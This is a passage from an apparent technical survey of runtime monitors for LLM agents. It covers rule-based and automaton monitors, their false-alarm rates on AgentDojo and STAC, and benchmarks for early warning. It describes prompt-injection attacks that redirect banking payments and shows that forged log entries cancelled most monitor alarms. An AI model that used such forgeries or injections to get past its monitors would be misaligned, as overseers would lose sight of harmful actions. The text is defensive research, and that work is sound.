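| At that call | 342 (17.7%) | 297 (61.5%) |
| Never | 577 (29.9%) | 129 (26.7%) |

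When the AgentDojo alarm came before the harmful call, the median lead was one call, the mean 2.19 and the maximum 13. One call is enough for a gate that stops the agent automatically, but not for a person who reads alerts while the agent keeps working, since the next call may follow within seconds. A gate could also act on the alarms that came at the harmful call itself.

The early alarms may also be less useful than they look. The monitor fires at the first risky call, even if that call belongs to the user's own task. Suppose a banking agent pays the user's electricity bill and then sends money to an attacker. The alarm at the first payment counts as an early warning, but the monitor would have raised it even without the attack. The published figures don't separate these alarms from alarms triggered by an earlier step of the attack.

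Early alarms are rare on STAC because Li and colleagues designed every call before the last to look harmless. Prefix depth and alignment scores can rise on these harmless-looking steps, so STAC would test them better if someone added harmless runs in which people compress files, delete duplicates and clear out old archives for ordinary reasons.

### When one run in 10,000 is harmful

Suppose that an office's agents make 10,000 runs a day and that one of them is harmful. At the AgentDojo rates, the monitor flags about 2,900 harmless runs every day and catches the harmful run on seven days out of ten. With the earlier formula,

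precision = (0.0001 × 0.701) / (0.0001 × 0.701 + 0.9999 × 0.293) ≈ 0.00024,

or one true alarm in about 4,200.

The small number of harmless runs makes this result uncertain, but the uncertainty matters little. The 95% interval for the benign firing rate is 22.0% to 37.8%, at which only one in 3,100 to 5,400 alarms would be true. Even at a rate of 15%, the low end of the estimate for ordinary tasks, only about one in 2,100 would be true.

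If the operator wants one alarm in ten to be true, the monitor may raise nine false alarms for each true one. With the same recall, the benign firing rate b must satisfy

0.9999 × b = 9 × 0.0001 × 0.701,

so b is about 0.063%. This allows a false alarm on one harmless run in roughly 1,600, while the rules fired on nearly one in three. The rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 460.

Showing that a monitor meets this target also takes far more data than AgentDojo has. If a monitor raised no alarms on 123 harmless runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate would still be 2.4%. Establishing a rate below 0.063% with the same confidence would take about 4,750 harmless runs without an alarm. An operator can collect that many from an agent in daily use, but has to check that none of them contains an attack.

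The rate of one harmful run in 10,000 is only an illustration, and an agent that reads email from strangers may face many more attacks. If one run in 100 were harmful, about one alarm in 42 would be true at the AgentDojo rates. A team might accept that for an agent that can make large payments, but it would have to review nearly 30% of all runs.

### Recordings of newer agents

The main results come from GPT-4o, so they may not hold for current agents. Recall counts only the attacks that succeed, and a newer model may resist crude planted instructions but follow subtler ones that lead to different calls. Across the 22 models whose undefended runs come with AgentDojo, the rules' recall ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%. A newer agent may also use more tools in an ordinary task, which would create more chances for a false alarm.

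*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) analysed more recent logs, saved from its evaluation of 13 models from six providers in all four AgentDojo workplaces. Replaying the five rules on such logs would require no further model calls, but a search found no replay of hand-written sequence rules on attacked runs of 2026 models.

### Predicting harm from the first steps

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure early warning directly. They mostly test language models as monitors, but their measures could also apply to an automaton with a partial-match score.

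*PreAct-Bench* (2026) has 1,000 sequences of five to ten steps, half ethical and half unethical. They come in pairs with the same visible task. In one example, an admissions officer publishes criteria, changes the weights in the marking scheme and discusses which applicants would suit which staff. Each step is defensible, but the hidden aim is to favour candidates with ties to particular professors. The monitor receives only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must predict whether such a step will follow.

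The score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Because half the sequences are unethical, a monitor that always predicts harm has precision 1/2 and recall 1, so its F1 is 0.667. This is a useful baseline for the published scores, which are based on all the steps before the openly unethical one.

| Monitor | F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
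| Always predicts harm | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 |
| Qwen3Guard models (trained to detect unsafe content) | 0.175 to 0.261 |

GPT-5 mini reached 0.852, but it also wrote the sequences. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers discarded annotators with an F1 below 0.3. Still, both GPT-5.4 and Gemma3-27B clearly extracted information from the early steps. Scores generally rose as the monitors received more of the steps.

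The ranking changes when harm is rarer. *PreAct-Bench* also estimates precision for a setting where 8% of cases are harmful, a figure based on how often chatbot users make malicious requests. In that setting, Gemma3-27B has a precision of only 35%, while GPT-5.4 has 100% but misses 31% of the unethical sequences. No model in this comparison had both a precision of at least 70% and a miss rate of at most 25%.

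A precision of 100% at 8% is a poor guide to precision when harm is much rarer. Even if GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on the 500 ethical sequences, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, if one run in 10,000 were harmful, only about one alarm in 90 would be true. That would still be far better than the AgentDojo rules, although the two tests use very different material. The steps in PreAct-Bench are sentences that describe what someone did, so an automaton would need a mapping from those sentences to symbols.

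*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also measures whether a warning comes too soon. Each of its 1,139 simulated agent runs is marked at the first turn that shows a sign of danger and at the turn where continuing would cause irreversible harm. The monitor reads the run turn by turn and may interrupt once. An interruption is well timed if it comes at or after the first marked turn but before the second.

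In the office example, suppose packaging a restricted record (p) is the first sign of danger and sending it (d) is the irreversible step. A monitor that interrupts when prefix depth reaches 1/2 stops the agent at p, which is well timed. A threshold of 1/4 stops it too early, at r, and the original alarm comes too late, at d.

On average, the 16 language models that Sun and colleagues tested interrupted too early in 46.6% of runs and were late in 0.4%. The best, GPT-4o, interrupted at the right time and named the right kind of risk in 40.7% of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 39.4%. GPT-4o may have had an advantage, because it made the first set of timing labels, which a second model and human reviewers checked. Every run contains a danger, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model interrupts a safe run. But an interruption before any sign of danger is much like a false alarm, and even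 GPT-4o made one in 31% of runs.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the models were reacting to words such as "transfer" and "knife", so they replaced these words with neutral ones and counted how many early interruptions became well timed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model QwQ-32B had each interrupted early in about 700 runs. Replacing the words corrected the timing in 115 of Gemini's runs and only 27 of QwQ-32B's. The researchers conclude that the open-weight models depend more on keywords, but the counts don't establish this. If replacing a word corrects an early interruption, the word probably helped cause it, so the 115 corrections are evidence that Gemini depended on keywords too. QwQ-32B may have interrupted early for other reasons.

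## Arguments, times and the origin of data

The two banking runs described at the start differ only in whether the payee's account number came from a lookup of past transactions or from a planted email. To tell the invoice payment from the theft, a monitor needs the calls' arguments and results as well as the tool names.

### Too many payees for a finite machine

To enforce the rule that no payment to an account p may come before a lookup that returned p, a designer could give the automaton two symbols for every account, one for a lookup that returns it and one for a payment to it. The automaton then needs a different state for every set of accounts that the lookups may have returned so far. If two different sets led to the same state, one of them would contain an account that the other lacks. A payment to that account should raise an alarm only if the set lacks it, but the automaton would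 respond the same way in both cases.

With N accounts there are 2^N such sets, so the machine needs 2^N + 1 states, one for each set plus the alarm state. For 20 accounts, that is more than a million. If the number of accounts has no limit, no finite machine is large enough.

A program outside the automaton could store the list of accounts and label each payment "known" or "unknown". The automaton would then need only two states. Several kinds of machine have built-in memory for such a list, and they differ in how much they can store.

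### Conditions, registers and sets

A symbolic automaton has conditions on its transitions instead of single symbols. As *Complex Event Forecasting with Prediction Suffix Trees* (2021) explains, the machine tests each new element against the conditions on the transitions out of its current state and follows the transitions whose conditions are true. One condition can cover infinitely many values, as the number intervals in *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) do. A bank's monitor could treat transfers of 1,000 euros or more differently from smaller ones. Praetor's limits on arguments are conditions of this kind.

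These conditions need no extra memory during a run, because the machine still stores only its state. But each condition applies to a single call, so the machine can't check whether two calls contain the same account number.

A register automaton can do this, because it has a fixed number of registers that each hold one value. A transition can store a value, overwrite it or compare it with a new one. One register is enough for the rule that a payment must go to the account the user approved most recently. *Runtime Verification Based on Register Automata* (Grigore, Distefano and colleagues, 2012) uses these automata to monitor Java programs. *Symbolic Register Automata* (2018) combines registers with conditions, so the payment rule could apply only to large payments.

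No fixed number of registers is enough for the payee rule. If a machine has k registers and the lookups return k + 1 different accounts, at least one of these accounts is in no register. The machine treats a payment to that account like a payment to an account that no lookup returned, since neither account number matches a register.

Grigore and colleagues also let a machine follow several possibilities at once, each with its own registers. A monitor can then track any number of restricted records and raise an alarm when the agent sends one outside. This works because the alarm depends on the agent having read that record earlier. The payee rule instead raises an alarm when an earlier event is missing, so the monitor needs the full list of known payees.

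*Set Augmented Finite Automata over Infinite Alphabets* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and Guha, 2023) extends finite automata with sets that can grow without limit. One of its examples requires every value that occurs with label a to have occurred earlier with label b, which is the same form as the payee rule. A machine with one set can check the payee rule. Each lookup adds accounts to the set, and a payment to an account outside the set raises the alarm. The memory grows with the number of different accounts, but 10,000 account numbers of 34 characters take about 340 kilobytes.

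These sets cannot replace registers, because the machine can never remove a value from them. For example, no fixed number of sets can check that each payment goes to the account from the latest lookup. *History-Register Automata* (Grigore and Tzevelekos, 2012) describes machines that have both registers and sets and can remove values from the sets. These machines can handle approvals that each allow one sending, if every approval has an identifier. The approval adds the identifier to a set and the sending removes it.

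Such a monitor can take little computation to run but a lot to analyse in advance. A program can always determine whether the monitor could ever reach its alarm state, but in the worst case the time needed grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

### The payee rule in MonPoly

Metric first-order temporal logic, the language of the MonPoly monitor, lets a designer write the rule directly:

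G ∀p (transfer(p) → ONCE known(p)).

Here ∀p means "for every p", and ONCE φ is true if φ is true now or was true at some earlier point. The rule means that at every point in the run, for every payee p, if the agent transfers money to p, then p is a known payee now or was one earlier. Kekatos and colleagues use a rule of the same form for email in the office environment, where the recipient must have appeared earlier, for example as a contact or a meeting participant.

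*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) explains that MonPoly takes the negated rule, transfer(p) ∧ ¬ONCE known(p), and reports every p that satisfies it, so the alarm names the payee. MonPoly evaluates the formula from the inside out and stores each intermediate result as a finite table. For the payee rule, this takes three steps per event.

1. Add any newly known payees to the table for ONCE known(p).
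2. List the payees of any transfers in the event.
3. Remove the payees that are in the table. Any payee left on the list causes an alarm.

MonPoly rejects formulas that could require an infinite table. For example, infinitely many account numbers satisfy ¬ONCE known(p) on its own, but only the payees of current transfers can satisfy the whole formula. MonPoly also rejects duties without a deadline, such as the rule that a notice must eventually follow every sending.

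The program can also add up values over time. In an example from Basin and colleagues, no user may withdraw more than $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and another $6,000 on day 30, which breaks the rule although each withdrawal is below the limit. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60, which is allowed because the two are more than 30 days apart.

| Monitor | What it can check | What it stores |
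|---|---|---|
| DFA | The order of symbols | One state |
| Symbolic automaton | Also conditions on the current call's arguments | One state |
| Register automaton | Also whether a value equals a stored one | One state and a fixed number of values |
| Automaton with registers and sets | Also whether a value has occurred before | One state and all the values it may need later |
| MonPoly | Relations among several values, time limits, counts and sums | Tables of values, some with times |

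In the worst case, MonPoly's memory use grows as a polynomial in the length of the log so far. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) proves a similar limit in terms of the amount of data in the log, under an added restriction on the rules. In the tests by Kekatos and colleagues, MonPoly used only 8 to 14 megabytes, even when they repeated the STAC log 50 times. But the repeated log has fewer than 18,000 entries, so this is weak evidence about memory use on a bank's full records. Researchers monitored a log of 26 billion events at Google by dividing it into slices and monitoring each one separately.

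### Fewer false alarms on payments and email

Kekatos and colleagues compared the payee and recipient rules with the corresponding general rules on GPT-4o's AgentDojo runs. The table gives results for each rule separately, so its figures differ from the earlier figures, which cover all five rules together.

| Workplace and rule | Recall | Harmless runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, any payment | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
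| Banking, payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| Office, any export | 42.5% | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |
| Office, email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |

The ratio of recall to benign firing rate rose from 1.8 to 2.9 in banking and from 2.8 to 3.6 in the office, so an alarm became more informative in both. Some of the lost recall may not matter much, since the general rule's recall also counts alarms on the user's own payments.

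The improvement on harmless runs was only five runs in banking and two in the office. The researchers therefore pooled the harmless runs of all the models recorded with AgentDojo, 700 in banking and 1,376 in the office. The new rules removed the alarm from 75 banking runs and 37 office runs, and added no alarms. McNemar's test, which checks whether changes in the two directions are equally likely, gave p-values of 5.3 × 10⁻²³ for banking and 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for the office.

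These p-values overstate the evidence. The new rules raise an alarm only where the general ones do, so they could not have added any. The pooled runs are also not independent, since the 700 banking runs are the same 25 tasks in 28 sets of recordings. The size of the change is more useful. In banking, removing 75 alarms from 700 runs lowers the benign firing rate by about 11 percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. In the office, the drop is 2.7 points, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4o.

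A benign firing rate of 24% is still much too high for blocking payments. The payee rule fires whenever a user pays someone for the first time, which is ordinary, and the other general rules also keep causing false alarms. When the researchers used both new rules alongside them in all four workplaces, the pooled benign firing rate fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%, while recall barely changed (69.9% to 69.4%).

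### Forged entries in the log

The payee rule depends on a correct list of known payees. Kekatos and colleagues built this list by searching earlier messages for account numbers in the format of a bank record. But outsiders write some of that text and can imitate the format.

To measure the danger, the researchers added a forged entry to each successful attack that the new rules had flagged. This cancelled the alarm in 379 of 403 banking runs (94%) and 201 of 203 office runs (99%). The agent took the same actions as before, so the forgery affected only the monitor.

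The repair counts a value as known only if it is in the result of a lookup that the agent itself made. Requiring the value to appear in a message marked as a tool result is not enough, because the office rule did that and failed. With the repair, no forged entry cancelled an alarm. Recall and the benign firing rate did not change, so the two versions would have scored the same on a test without forgeries.

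The repair does not help if an attacker can forge a lookup or control the tool that answers it. A genuine result can also contain text from an attacker, such as the description of an incoming payment, so the program must take account numbers only from fields that the bank fills in. The list also includes everyone who has sent the user money, so an attacker could get on it by making a small payment. Including only accounts that the user has paid would prevent this but cause more false alarms, for instance when the user refunds a customer.

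Kekatos and colleagues propose three further requirements: a known contact must predate the session, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee needs explicit confirmation. They could not test these because the recorded runs lack the necessary fields.

### Recording where a value came from

Finding an account number in a log shows that the number was there, but not that the agent took it from there. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) therefore traces each argument to the facts needed to derive it, and those facts to particular passages in the sources. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends linking the sources, arguments and result of each call to whatever later uses the result.

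*Agent-Sentry* (2026) has the agent report each argument's source in extra fields, which the system removes before the tool runs. This is easy to add to an existing agent, but an agent that follows a planted instruction may also report the wrong source.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, instead attach a label to each value as the agent works, listing the value's sources and its trust level. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps both lists of sources and the lower trust level. Their system, PACT, then checks each argument according to its role. If a user asks the agent to email a summary of a web page, the page may determine the body of the message but not the recipient.

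PACT made no errors on the paper's diagnostic tests when it was given correct labels. In full AgentDojo runs, it had to infer the labels. With the three strongest of five models, it stopped every attack, but the agents completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of their tasks. That was 8 to 16 percentage points more than with CaMeL, an earlier defence that was equally secure. On 20 real tools, PACT identified the source of a value correctly 77.4% of the time. When the source is in doubt, it assumes the less trusted one, which protects the user but blocks legitimate work. PACT does not protect against harmful text in an argument that may contain outside material, such as an email body.

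### What the benchmarks do not record

Kekatos and colleagues counted how many of the recorded runs contain the information that such rules need.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | none | none | none |
| State before and after an action | none | none | none |

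Better logging alone would not supply the missing approvals, because AgentDojo users never get the chance to give them. In τ-bench, the user writes about seven messages per run. In just over half of the runs, the user gave permission before a change, always in reply to a message in which the agent had made no tool call, so the user was answering a proposal rather than making the original request. A benchmark that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would let researchers measure both recall and false alarms for approval rules.

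The next table lists the twelve fields that the researchers want in every log entry, with examples of how a monitor could use them.

| Fields | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Check how long ago something happened |
| Actor, session identifier | Follow a task across agents and sessions |
| Tool, action, object, recipient | Identify what the agent did, and to what or whom |
| Source, trust domain | Check where a value came from and whether to trust it |
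| Approval identifier | Match an approval to one particular action |
| State before, state after | Check whether the action took effect |

Software that runs an agent has access to the arguments, the time and the origin of the data when it makes a call, according to Kekatos and colleagues, so recording them should add little overhead. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, treats timing and permissions as separate kinds of information, and a system may record one without the other.

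### A verdict that depends on the clock

Because the benchmarks have no timestamps, Kekatos and colleagues wrote short logs of their own to test rules about time. One rule allows an agent to export a record only if someone consented within the last 24 hours. Its negated form for MonPoly is

export(o) ∧ ¬ONCE[0,24] consent(o),

where o is the record and [0,24] limits ONCE to the last 24 hours. In the test log, the agent exports the same record three times.

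| Hour | Event | Time since latest consent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Consent | – | – |
| 12 | Export | 12 hours | Allowed |
| 48 | Export | 48 hours | Violation |
| 50 | Consent | – | – |
| 60 | Export | 10 hours | Allowed |

A monitor that checked only the order of events would allow all three exports, since consent came before each one. The log was written to illustrate the rule, so it isn't evidence of how often real agents act on expired consent.

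*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses MonPoly to check each action of a running group of agents before it takes effect. One rule allows an agent to contact patients only if another agent has queried the patient database within the past hour. Agents must send each other structured messages with named fields, so the monitor can read the arguments it needs without interpreting free text. In tests on healthcare, supply-chain and travel applications, no attack succeeded, and the checks added an average delay of 4.87%. However, Kekatos and colleagues note that the tests used only 20 synthetic queries per application, too few to rule out occasional failures.

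## How many attack patterns a fixed set of rules can cover

A person wrote the payee rule by deciding what a bank should forbid. An operator can instead mine rules from recorded attacks by finding short sequences of calls that many of the attacks share. Mined rules may fail on an agent built on a different model, because the same planted goal may lead to different calls.

A preprint from August 2026 claims that there is a mathematical limit on how well such rules can work. Its author mined eight rules from attacks on one model, then tested them on eight models in AgentDojo's simulated bank. Recall was 68% to 75% on GPT models and DeepSeek, but only 6% to 13% on versions of Gemini. Mining new rules from attacks on Gemini did not help. The preprint concludes that these attacks are too varied for any small set of rules to cover, and that finite automata are therefore unsuitable for monitoring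 Gemini. The argument holds for rules that each match a single pattern, but not for finite automata in general.

### The claimed bound

Each mined rule pairs a trigger with a completion, for example reading a file and later sending money. Suppose every attack belongs to exactly one such pattern, and number the patterns by how common they are, so that p₁ is the share of attacks with the commonest pattern, p₂ the share with the next, and so on. The top-n coverage is the combined share of the n commonest patterns:

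C_n = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n.

If each rule matches one attack pattern, a monitor with n fixed rules has a recall of at most C_n, the combined share of attacks that belong to the n most common patterns. This is because n rules can catch only the attacks that belong to n patterns, and no other set of n patterns has a larger combined share.

Shannon entropy measures how widely the attacks are spread over the patterns, in bits:

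H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + … .

The entropy of the attack patterns is 0 if all attacks have the same pattern and log₂ m if m patterns are equally common. The preprint reports about 0.24 bits for GPT models and DeepSeek, which is the entropy of two patterns with shares of 96% and 4%, and 2.81 bits for Gemini. Across the eight models, the correlation between entropy and recall is −0.87, where −1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a falling line.

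The author therefore proposes measuring the entropy of a sample of attacks before deployment. The operator would use an automaton if the entropy is below 0.5 bits, or a probabilistic monitor such as ProbGuard if it is high.

The formula printed for the rules mistakenly requires the completion to follow the trigger, so a monitor that implemented it as printed would treat the attack as compliance. For a trigger t and a completion c, the rule should be G(t → ¬F c), meaning that c must never follow t. The tested monitor caught attacks, so it presumably used the intended formula.

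### One automaton for many patterns

Suppose a banking agent has five tools that read outside text and eight that send money or data out. That makes 5 × 8 = 40 pairs of trigger and completion. If all 40 are equally common in attacks, eight rules that each match one pair catch at most 20% of the attacks. A single automaton with three states can catch them all, because it leaves its start state when the agent calls any of the five reading tools and raises the alarm when the agent then calls any of the eight sending tools.

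Any finite collection of regular patterns can be combined into one finite automaton, because the union of finitely many regular languages is regular. An automaton that raises an alarm on every run has 100% recall whatever the entropy. A general limit on the recall of finite automata would therefore have to account for false alarms, which this limit does not do.

The author also applies the bound to regular expressions, network-attack signatures and lists of permitted behaviour. Regular expressions can match unions too. In *Towards automatic generation of vulnerability-based signatures*, Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006) worked on signatures that match every exploit of a given software flaw, including disguised variants. A list of permitted behaviour, such as Dang's Praetor profile, catches whatever is not on it, so it doesn't need more entries when attacks are more varied. An unusual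 attack may be easier to catch.

In AgentDojo's recorded runs, the five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues had a recall of at least 48.4% on every undefended model. These models include Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) also used in their tests in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. The preprint puts the ceiling for any eight-rule automaton on Gemini at about 30%. The recall figure does not directly refute that ceiling, because the Gemini versions may differ and the 48.4% covers all four workplaces, but it suggests that broad rules can do much better on Gemini than the mined ones did.

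In banking, the same rules also raised false alarms on most of GPT-4o's harmless runs. A threshold on a partial-match score involves the same tradeoff between catching more attacks and raising more false alarms. For a two-step pattern, a threshold of 1/2 would catch every completion, whether or not the rules list it, because the trigger alone would raise an alarm.

*AIR* (2026), a system that detects and repairs agents' mistakes, illustrates the choice between narrow and broad rules with examples that GPT-5 wrote for a household robot. A rule against putting a metal fork in the microwave may miss other dangerous objects, while a rule that warns of fire whenever the robot uses a microwave would interrupt ordinary cooking. The researchers' own sets had 25 rules for 750 coding tasks and 20 for 250 household tasks. A short list can evidently cover many tasks when each rule describes a kind of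 danger, although these rules were written for the tasks in the test.

### High entropy with high coverage

Entropy can also be a poor guide for rules that match only one pattern each. Suppose 90% of attacks share one pattern and the other 10% are spread evenly over 2²⁰ patterns, about a million. The entropy is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × (20 + log₂ 10) ≈ 0.14 + 2.33 ≈ 2.5 bits.

This is close to the figure for Gemini, yet a single rule covers 90% of the attacks.

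Password researchers met this problem long ago. An attacker who tries the n most common passwords succeeds with probability C_n, just as a monitor with n single-pattern rules does. According to Glaser's *Exploring Marginal Guesswork with the Theorem of Berry-Esséen* (2025), Pliam proved in 2000 that entropy alone sets no lower limit on the number of guesses needed for a given chance of success. In *The science of guessing*, Bonneau analysed almost 70 million passwords and rejected entropy as a measure of how hard they are to guess, partly because no sample of realistic size is large enough to estimate it.

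Low entropy guarantees high coverage. The entropy H is an average of log₂(1/p), where p is each pattern's share. The smallest of these values is log₂(1/p₁), where p₁ is the share of the most common pattern, so p₁ is at least 2^(−H). At 0.24 bits, that share must be at least about 85%. An accurate entropy test could therefore show that a few narrow rules are enough, but a high result would not show that they are too few.

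However, the proof of the preprint's accuracy guarantee has a gap. The guarantee is that about 51 attacks are enough to estimate the entropy to within 0.3 bits, with 95% confidence, if there are at most three patterns. The proof relies on the assumption that no attack can add more to the average than the logarithm of the number of patterns. With two patterns, that limit would be 1 bit, but if their shares are 96% and 4%, an attack with the rarer pattern adds log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits.

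An operator can avoid these problems by measuring coverage directly. The simplest way is to mine the rules from some of the recorded attacks and count how many of the remaining attacks those rules catch. The operator can then apply the same rules to harmless runs and count the false alarms.

### Problems in the Gemini data

The entropy figures cover only patterns from attacks that the monitor missed, so a pattern's share of those misses does not limit the monitor's recall on all attacks. On GPT models and DeepSeek, the eight rules missed 25% to 32% of attacks. If 96% of those misses share one pattern, a ninth rule for that pattern could raise recall to about 99%.

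Seven clusters make up 40% of the Gemini attacks that the original eight rules miss. If each cluster can be written as a rule, seven rules would catch that 40%. The preprint gives a lower ceiling for eight rules, 27% in one place and 31% in another. Adding the seven rules to the original eight would raise recall on all Gemini attacks from 6–13% to 44–48%. The rules mined from Gemini's own attacks may therefore have failed because the mining method did not turn these clusters into working rules.

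The figure of 2.81 bits is also wrong for the full set of missed attacks. It equals log₂ 7, the entropy of seven equally common patterns, and leaves out 81 attacks that fitted no cluster. If each of those counts as its own pattern, the entropy is about 5.9 bits. Even without the count of 81, the published figure is too low, because no cluster has a share above 7%, which implies an entropy of at least log₂(1/0.07), or 3.8 bits.

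The correction makes Gemini's attacks look more varied, so the contrast with the GPT models remains. The correlation is much less certain. For eight data points with a correlation of −0.87, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from −0.98 to −0.43, while the preprint reports −0.98 to −0.78. The eight models are also not independent, because several belong to the same family. Leaving out one model at a time barely changes the correlation, but when one Gemini version is left out, the others remain in the data.

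Any other difference between Gemini and the other models could produce a similar correlation. The author notes that Gemini tends to make shorter chains of calls and request more calls in parallel. A rule can miss an attack if the log lists parallel calls in the wrong order. In that case, treating the calls of one turn as unordered might recover some of the lost recall without new patterns.

A search found no published reply to the preprint and no replication. All the attacks took place in one simulated bank, and the models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025 or earlier. The recall figures are therefore a poor guide to current agents, even those from the same companies.

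### Moving rules to another model

Newer work on ordinary tasks confirms that models with similar abilities can act differently. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares coding agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two solved the same share of tasks on one benchmark but divided their work differently between editing and testing code.

*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the tool use of 18 models in customer service. To cancel a flight, every agent must call cancel_reservation, but only some look up the reservation first. The paper scored how often models agreed on such optional calls and how similarly they ordered calls and reused results. Models from the same family scored 5.9 percentage points higher than models from different families. This modest difference would not by itself explain a fall in recall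 from 75% to 6%.

Distinguishing necessary calls from optional ones is useful when mining rules from recorded attacks. Every attack that steals money through a bank's tools needs a call that moves money, but checking the balance first is optional. If all the recorded attacks come from a model that always checks, a miner may include the check in the rule, which will then miss attacks by models that skip it. Removing the check fixes this, but the rule then fires on more ordinary payments.

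Recording attacks on several models would help identify the optional calls. *Divergent Paths* (2026) predicts the outcome of agent runs. Training on runs from one model gave an average AUROC of 0.795 on a model left out of training. Training on runs from two models raised it to 0.835, close to the score of about 0.86 when the training data included the tested model. All the models worked on the same tasks, so the gain came from the variety of models.

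*OpenClawBench* (2026) found a similarly small loss with a language model trained to detect risky conduct, such as continuing after a tool returns an error. When the training data left out one of six agent models, the detector's F1 on that model was 0.767, compared with 0.793 when the data included it. The detector read the text of each run, which gave it far more information than an automaton gets from tool names alone.

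Detectors handle a change of tools much worse than a change of model. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic runs, and tested them on AgentDojo, where only 7 of the 67 tools had appeared in training. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. Detectors of the same kinds scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks. The highest score came from a detector that reads the full text. It is less impressive than it looks because five fixed phrases occur in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless runs.

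Switching to a learned monitor, as the preprint recommends for varied attacks, can lead to many false alarms. In another test, Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names from a detector that reads sequences of calls, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Training the detector with some tool names randomly hidden kept the rate between 5.3% and 7.0%. A mined automaton tends to miss attacks instead, because it treats an unfamiliar tool as o and raises no alarm.

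Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, which asks a language model whether each action serves a goal that the user did not set. It needed no training on either collection, and its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.93. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 88.3% of the successful attacks and 3.8% of the harmless runs. If 2% of runs were hijacked, about one in three of its alarms would be correct. With an open-weight Llama model as the judge, fewer than one in ten would be correct.

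Rules can also become outdated even when the model stays the same, because operators add tools and users bring new tasks. *AutoSpec* (2026) starts with rules written by experts and automatically revises them using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules remain readable, so a person can check each change. Revising mined rules this way would require many recent harmless runs among the labelled ones, because a revision that catches a new attack may also make the rule fire on ordinary work.

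## Running the monitor in a deployed system

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session after it ends and sends suspicious ones to people. A monitor that runs after the session doesn't have to be fast, and its false alarms don't interrupt anyone's work, but it detects harmful actions too late to prevent them.

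In *FINHARNESS*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judging tool calls before and after they ran, using a simulated financial agent, 107 attacks and 107 harmless requests. When GPT-4o judged each call afterwards, 38.3% of the attacks succeeded, the same share as with no judge. When it judged each call beforehand, 17.8% succeeded. With the earlier check, the agent also approved fewer of the harmless requests, 36.4% instead of 43.9%.

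### Four conditions for prevention

A gate holds each call until the monitor decides. Ferrando proves that a gate prevents every violation of a safety rule under four conditions:

1. Every effect passes through the gate.
2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate checks the effects that have actually occurred.
3. The gate rejects every call that would break the rule.
4. A rejected call has no effect, and the gate also holds back any call on which the monitor fails to give a verdict.

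The proof is by induction. Let L be the set of effect sequences that keep the rule, including the empty sequence. Suppose the completed effects so far form a sequence u in L, and the agent requests another effect x. If the gate blocks x, the completed sequence is still u. If the gate releases x, the new sequence ux is in L by conditions 3 and 4. By condition 1, the sequence cannot grow in any other way, and by condition 2, u is the sequence that the gate checked. The run starts with the empty sequence, so its completed effects always form a sequence in L.

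The proof does not cover harmless calls. A gate that blocks everything meets all four conditions.

| Condition | How it can fail in the office |
|---|---|
| Every effect passes the gate | The gate covers the email tool, but a script in the shell can also send files |
| One at a time | Two sends in the same turn both pass on one approval |
| The gate rejects every unsafe call | The mapping labels a send as o, or the monitor counts a forged log entry as an approval |
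| Rejection holds | The monitor takes too long and the gate releases the call anyway |

The first condition is hard to meet in a large system. Ferrando's software can hold a call to a tool that a programmer has connected to it. It can observe many of the agent's other steps but not hold them, and it doesn't cover a program that contacts a service directly. When an agent delegates a task to an agent on another machine, the gate can stop the request but can't control what the other agent does after receiving it.

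### Attempts and effects

A monitor that counts a blocked attempt as a violation blocks every later call, as in the office example at the start. Under the rule against sending the record before the user approves it, one early attempt would stop the agent from sending it even after approval.

Resetting the monitor after every rejection would fix this case but cause problems in others. Suppose the user has approved a report, and the gate blocks it because it contains a password. If the reset erases the approval, the gate will also block the corrected report. A reset can also be dangerous. If the user has withdrawn the agent's access to an account, erasing the record of that withdrawal restores the access.

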